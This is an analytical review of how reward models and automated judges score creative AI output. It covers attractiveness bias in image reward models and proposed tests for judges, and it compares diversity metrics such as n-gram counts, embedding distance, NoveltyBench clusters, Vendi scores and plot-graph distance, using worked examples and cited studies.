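Attractive faces bias image reward models, and this bias is harder to hide because it concerns the picture itself. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces by quality. Participants thought all the pictures were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, they tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive.

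The researchers then edited 40 features of faces, one at a time, and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the models. The researchers also used one of the models to optimise pictures for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the image generator PixArt-α, this raised the reward from 0.284 to 0.348 by making the faces more attractive, contrary to the prompt. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

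Mannering and colleagues reduced the bias by adjusting each score for the face's attractiveness, as predicted by a second model. For one reward model and image generator, this cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 with little change to the scores. A correction for typicality bias would work in much the same way, by subtracting a term for familiar wording.

Developers can only make such corrections for a feature they have identified, can measure and believe shouldn't affect the score. Attractiveness and authors' names meet all three conditions, at least when the user hasn't asked for them. AI style is harder to correct for, since some of what makes AI stories recognisable, such as detail, may also make them better.

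### When people recognise value later

Even a judge without these biases would still learn from people's current opinions, which may be wrong about the most original work. Licuanan (2007) argues that people may underestimate the originality of highly novel ideas in particular, and so reject them too early. *Why The Ideas We Overlook Are Often The Most Creative* (Dean, 2026) describes research by the psychologist Berg, who found that people often fail to pick out their best early ideas because the ideas are still too abstract to show their potential.

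The University of Utah's article gives the example of hand sanitising in nineteenth-century hospitals, which took years to be accepted. An automated judge trained on most doctors' ratings at the time would have given the proposal a low score, and would have done so more reliably the more accurately it predicted those ratings.

In that case, the proposal was already good, but the raters lacked the knowledge to see it. A judge that knew more than the raters might have done better. In other cases, the value depends on what happens afterwards. The Picbreeder picture that resembled a donut became important because other users later evolved it into a skull, and a judge could not have predicted this from the picture.

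An automated judge could assess an idea by predicting its future impact. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* also uses SciJudge, a model that predicts how often a research idea will be cited. Its predictions matched annotators' judgments of impact in 46 of 60 cases, but the annotators were also guessing at future impact, so this comparison doesn't show whether SciJudge can predict actual citations.

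Developers could also avoid training against stories that divide the judges. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), the majority of a three-model panel agreed with a human rater 66% of the time, and 75% of the time when the panel was unanimous. A split is therefore a sign of a less reliable verdict. Developers could set the advantage of these stories to zero, so that training neither reinforced nor discouraged them directly. This would also protect some bad stories, and it would not help an original story that all the judges disliked.

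### What a judge should have to pass

Existing tests mostly ask whether a judge agrees with people. *CreativityPrism* (2025), for example, uses the Alternative Annotator Test, which asks whether a judge matches a group of annotators at least as well as another human annotator would. But it includes only tasks on which people agree reasonably well with each other. For a judge to serve as a reward, I'd want it to pass four further tests:

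1. **Nonsense and irrelevant changes.** The judge should prefer real stories to scrambled ones and notice when a story answers the wrong prompt. Its verdict should stay the same when someone reverses the order of the stories, changes the author's name or pads a story with needless detail.
2. **Disputed work.** Experts should rate a set of stories that includes the ones they disagree about. The judge should predict how widely their opinions vary as well as the average, so that it can distinguish a story that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of them love.
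3. **Training.** Developers should train a model on the judge's scores and have readers rate its stories at several points without knowing which came from which. If the score keeps rising after the readers' ratings start to fall, the judge is fit for use only up to that point. Readers should also check whether good stories of unusual kinds are disappearing.
4. **Later recognition.** A judge trained only on text from before a certain date should rate works from around that date, without their authors' names. It should identify the ones that later readers came to value better than critics did at the time.

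The fourth test is the hardest to run. Current language models' training data includes information about which books became classics, so the judge would need training data that ends before the books in the test gained that status. The set would also have to include works that critics dismissed and nobody rediscovered. Otherwise, a judge could pass by favouring anything that critics disliked.

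## Do diversity scores measure creative variety?

Even a judge that passed all four tests would rate one story at a time. To find out whether training has made a model repetitive, researchers have to compare its stories with one another, which they usually do with a program. Several programs are in common use, and their results can differ on which of two models is more varied.

### Four measures on four openings

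Suppose someone asks two models, four times each, for the first line of a story set by the sea. Model A writes "Elias lit the lamp" twice and "Mara sold the boat" twice. Model B describes one event in four ways: "Elias lit the lamp", "The keeper kindled his light", "A lamp flared under Elias's match" and "Old Elias set his lantern burning".

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. "Elias lit the lamp" contains three two-word sequences ("Elias lit", "lit the" and "the lamp"). Model A's four lines contain 12, six of them distinct, so it scores 50%. Model B's 17 sequences are all distinct, so it scores 100%.

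Mean embedding distance compares meaning instead of wording. The distance between two lines is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, and an average of about 0.8 among one model's answers to a prompt. If A's two ideas are therefore 0.3 apart and B's four lines are 0.2 apart, both models have a mean distance of 0.2. (Model A has four pairs at 0.3 and two pairs of identical lines at zero.)

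*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts clusters of equivalent answers. (This is not the team behind verbalized sampling.) It treats two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so changing only the characters' names doesn't make a new story. A program compares each answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing cluster. The answer joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none does. Model A should get two clusters and Model B one.

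The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, adapts a measure that ecologists use for the effective number of species. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between all n texts, divides the matrix by n and finds its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

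According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. If the lamp and the boat lines had a similarity of zero, Model A's eigenvalues would be 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and its score would be 2. With the more realistic similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0, and the score falls to 1.53. Model B's eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and its score is 1.80.

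| Measure | Model A (two ideas, each repeated) | Model B (one idea, four wordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 50% | 100% |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clusters of equivalent answers | 2 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 1.53 | 1.80 |

Model A would be more useful to someone looking for a story idea, but it scores higher only on cluster count. Model B has a higher Vendi score because its outputs have three small differences in wording, while Model A's have one larger difference.

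The cluster count also has a weakness, because it relies on an imperfect classifier to decide whether two answers match. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of 100 new pairs (71% according to an appendix). If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 21% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would split 88% of sets of ten equivalent answers into more than one cluster. A difference of half a cluster between two models therefore doesn't mean much unless it holds across many prompts.

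### What readers notice

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings against people's judgements. Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, with three ratings for each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately.

Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form, but the correlation for form was not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators gave the pair only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

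The researchers then compared 18 models on 279 prompts using 25 measures, which they grouped into five dimensions: meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D is the average distance between random answers, between different models' answers to the same prompt, or within one model's answers to the same prompt. An N of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. For embeddings, the distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.91. It was only 0.34 for BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close an answer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

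Two chatbots can introduce the same lighthouse story with different pleasantries, so differences in wording don't necessarily give a reader more creative variety.

In a comparison of 15 models released from 2024 to 2026, different models' answers became 10.0% closer together when measured by embeddings but 9.6% further apart when measured by sentence matching. The evidence that individual models had become more repetitive was mostly consistent. Distances between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. The models differed in size and design, so the trend can't be attributed to any particular change in training.

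Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap between embeddings and ideas when they reworded a prompt to get more varied metaphors. When one version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas, based on a language model's label for the idea in each answer, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so the count of ideas is uncertain too.

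### Plots, feelings and beginnings

One response is to measure the parts of a story that matter to readers. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes studies of lost diversity for measuring repeated words or embedding distances without specifying which properties of a narrative are worth preserving.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, examines two such properties, a story's emotional arc (how its feeling changes from beginning to end) and its type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even in models whose training was designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the preference data implicitly favours certain arcs and openings, and that training exploits and amplifies this. The result fits the earlier objection that a diversity bonus protects only the differences it measures. A model could earn a bonus for embedding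 distance with stories about a lighthouse, a bakery and a space station, even if every story began with somebody waking up to silence and ended in quiet hope.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) proposes a measure of how much two plots differ. A language model turns each story into a graph whose nodes are characters, places, objects and events, and whose links record who does what, to whom and in which order. To compare two stories, the model estimates how many changes would turn one graph into the other, then divides by the size of the larger graph. "He saw the body. He ran away" and "He noticed the corpse. He fled" have a distance of zero. Having breakfast before leaving the house and having it afterwards are four changes apart, because the links for the order of events must change.

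Sahu and colleagues tested this measure against a ranking they built themselves, not against human judgements. The ranking treated a story paired with itself as least diverse, followed by the story paired with a version with half the words replaced by synonyms, a version with the events reversed, and finally a story written for a different prompt. Their measure had a correlation of 0.889 with this ranking, compared with 0.852 for the best embedding distance and 0.654 for the Vendi score. This is a sensible check for obvious faults, but they decided in advance that reordering events matters more than rewording, which is also what they designed the measure to detect.

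Their own method fine-tunes a model on text that combines passages from a base model with passages from its post-trained version. Markers show which passages came from the base model, and the trained model learns to insert the markers itself. They compared this with fine-tuning on the same text without the markers. With the largest recent model they tried, Qwen3-32B, the two measures ranked the results in nearly opposite orders:

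| Version | Embedding distance | Plot distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.253 | 0.466 |
| Fine-tuned without markers | 0.391 | 0.376 |
| Fine-tuned with markers | 0.301 | 0.478 |

A developer who looked only at embeddings would choose the version with the least varied plots.

Sahu and colleagues also asked three people to compare sets of five very short stories that Llama 3.1 8B wrote before and after the researchers trained it. On a separate set of stories, training had raised the model's embedding distance by 48%, its plot distance by 49% and its Vendi score by 63%. People judged the trained model's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons but more diverse in only 57.4%, and the study was too small to distinguish that second result from an even split. So people noticed an improvement, but it may not have been the increase in diversity that the scores measured.

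Karouzos and colleagues also measured logical variety, using a model that predicts whether two texts contradict each other. On stories, the final Think model scored 1.12 for contradiction, almost as high as the RL-Zero models' 1.15, although it had lost far more variety in meaning. Stories can contradict each other over small details, such as whether the keeper is called Elias or Marguerite, so this score probably doesn't detect a loss of variety in plot.

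### When the reward is also the test

These disagreements matter more once a measure becomes part of the reward. Suppose an embedding model places stories with different settings far apart, even when their plots are the same. Training on those distances will reward changing the setting, and a test that uses the same model will count each change as success. The test can then confirm that training raised the reward, but not that the plots became more varied.

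DARLING's NoveltyBench scores have a version of this problem because they share human labels with its reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* used embedding distance both as a reward and as a reported score.

The usual remedy is to test with a different embedding model, but *One Model, Many Modes* suggests that this is a weak check, because embedding models seem to share blind spots. The paper ranked 60 combinations of five sampling methods, three models and four datasets by the diversity of their outputs. The rankings from three embedding models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.67 with the ranking from a language-model judge. Random noise can't explain the gap, because each measure gave almost the same ranking when the prompts were split in half.

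Diversity is better tested with a different kind of measure from the one used in the reward. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos kept embedding and word-sequence measures out of their reward so that training could not exploit them. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) tested its models on NoveltyBench as well as on its own measures.

Diversity scores from language-model judges also depend on which model does the judging. The five judges in *One Model, Many Modes* agreed much less about diversity (0.39) than about novelty. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, gave scores averaging 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the others' on a five-point scale.

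Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure diversity with a base model instead of embeddings or judges. They run the model on a set of answers in sequence and measure how hard each one is to predict from those before it. If the answers are repetitive, the later ones become easy to predict. On a benchmark with human judgements of diversity, their measure was slightly less accurate than the strongest embedding method on the set where it did best (0.846 compared with 0.897), but it is likely to make different mistakes from embedding methods.

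### Variety without value

All these measures can reward nonsense. Scrambling "Elias lit the lamp" gives "lit lamp Elias the", "lamp the lit Elias" and "the Elias lamp lit". Together with the original, these lines contain 12 two-word sequences with no repeats, so they get a perfect score even though they use only four different words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable measure should give no credit for shuffled word order or nonsense words, because people don't consider them more diverse.

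More varied wording may not make a story seem more original. Tutone and colleagues compared seven automatic measures with people's ratings of stories and found little agreement. One measure of distinct word sequences had a weak negative correlation with ratings of surprise, originality and value.

NoveltyBench's utility score combines variety with quality to avoid rewarding nonsense. It is based on a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another, so each later answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before. An answer's quality counts only if the answer starts a new cluster. If every opening above scored 8 out of 10 for quality, Model A would have a utility of 4.4 (with its lines in the order given) and Model B 2.7.

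Models can rank differently on utility than on the number of distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 6.74 out of ten. GPT-4o gave only 2.88 but had the higher utility (3.27 against 2.81). Utility depends on a reward model for its quality scores, so any bias that model has towards familiar writing also affects utility. The thresholds that Albalak and colleagues used depend on a reward model in the same way.

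### What people would have written

A diversity score also needs a baseline, such as people's answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, and it suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight of the researchers answered Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

People repeat each other too. Two of the eight researchers named Maryam Mirzakhani when asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, so a model that never repeated an answer would be more varied than this group. Skobelev and colleagues found that some models are more varied than human data, so a higher diversity score isn't always an improvement. The eight all worked or studied at one university, and they describe their answers as an approximate lower limit on human diversity.

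Without human answers, it is hard to tell a model's habits from the effect of the prompt. The claim that models form a "hivemind" rested partly on how often their answers to the same prompt had an embedding similarity above 0.8. The original study compared these with answers to different prompts, which typically had a similarity of 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the models' answers still converge, but less than the first comparison suggested. The models' most common metaphor for time, a river, goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from online workers, but suspected that language models had written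 most of them.

In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 narrative features, such as who narrates and how the conflict ends. Different models' stories for the same prompt were 41% closer together than their stories for different prompts with similar content. Leaving out the features most related to each prompt barely changed the figure, but this removed only about two features per prompt. The similar prompts could also call for quite different plots. People writing to the same prompt would presumably converge too, but the study included no human stories, so it can't show by how much.

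### Which repairs survive a change of measure

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos make the strongest case that a repaired reward made stories more varied. Human readers' judgments and a measure outside the reward both support their claim, although training on fiction accounts for much of the gain.

DPWriter's gain also holds when diversity is measured with NoveltyBench's clusters instead of word sequences, though human readers didn't assess it. A count of shades confirms the gain in *Forty Shades of Blue*, but only on a simple question.

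DARLING's advantage is less certain, since other teams who used it to train Qwen models found little or no advantage, even though cluster counts are close to what it rewards. Creative priming still leads on the Vendi score, but only narrowly. IPS-GRPO's gains on puzzles don't depend on any of these measures, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on stories.

There is stronger evidence for the problem these rewards are meant to fix than for their ability to fix it. Embeddings and Vendi scores show the problem, as does Khoriaty and colleagues' surprise measure, which fell at every stage of OLMo-2's post-training. Only the measures of wording and logic do not show it clearly.

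### Designing a better test

A convincing evaluation would train two copies of one model, one with ordinary GRPO and the other with the repaired reward, and collect many stories from each for prompts that neither had seen. The researchers would choose their measures before looking at any results, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* did. That 2026 study treats diversity as something no single score captures, and it preregistered a set of measures. At least one measure should be of a different kind from anything in the reward, and another should cover plot or emotional arc. The researchers would also test each measure on scrambled stories, since any measure that rates them as highly varied is unsafe to use without a quality threshold.

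Readers would then see sets of stories from each model, and from people whose writing predates chatbots. Asking which set is "more diverse" is risky because people tend to let quality affect their ratings of diversity. It might be better to use NoveltyBench's question, whether someone who has read one story would gain anything from the next, and to ask it only about stories that readers have already judged to be good. If readers favoured one model 57.4% of the time, as they did in Sahu and colleagues' test of diversity, the study would need about 175 independent comparisons to distinguish that from an even split, whereas the earlier test used 50 prompts.
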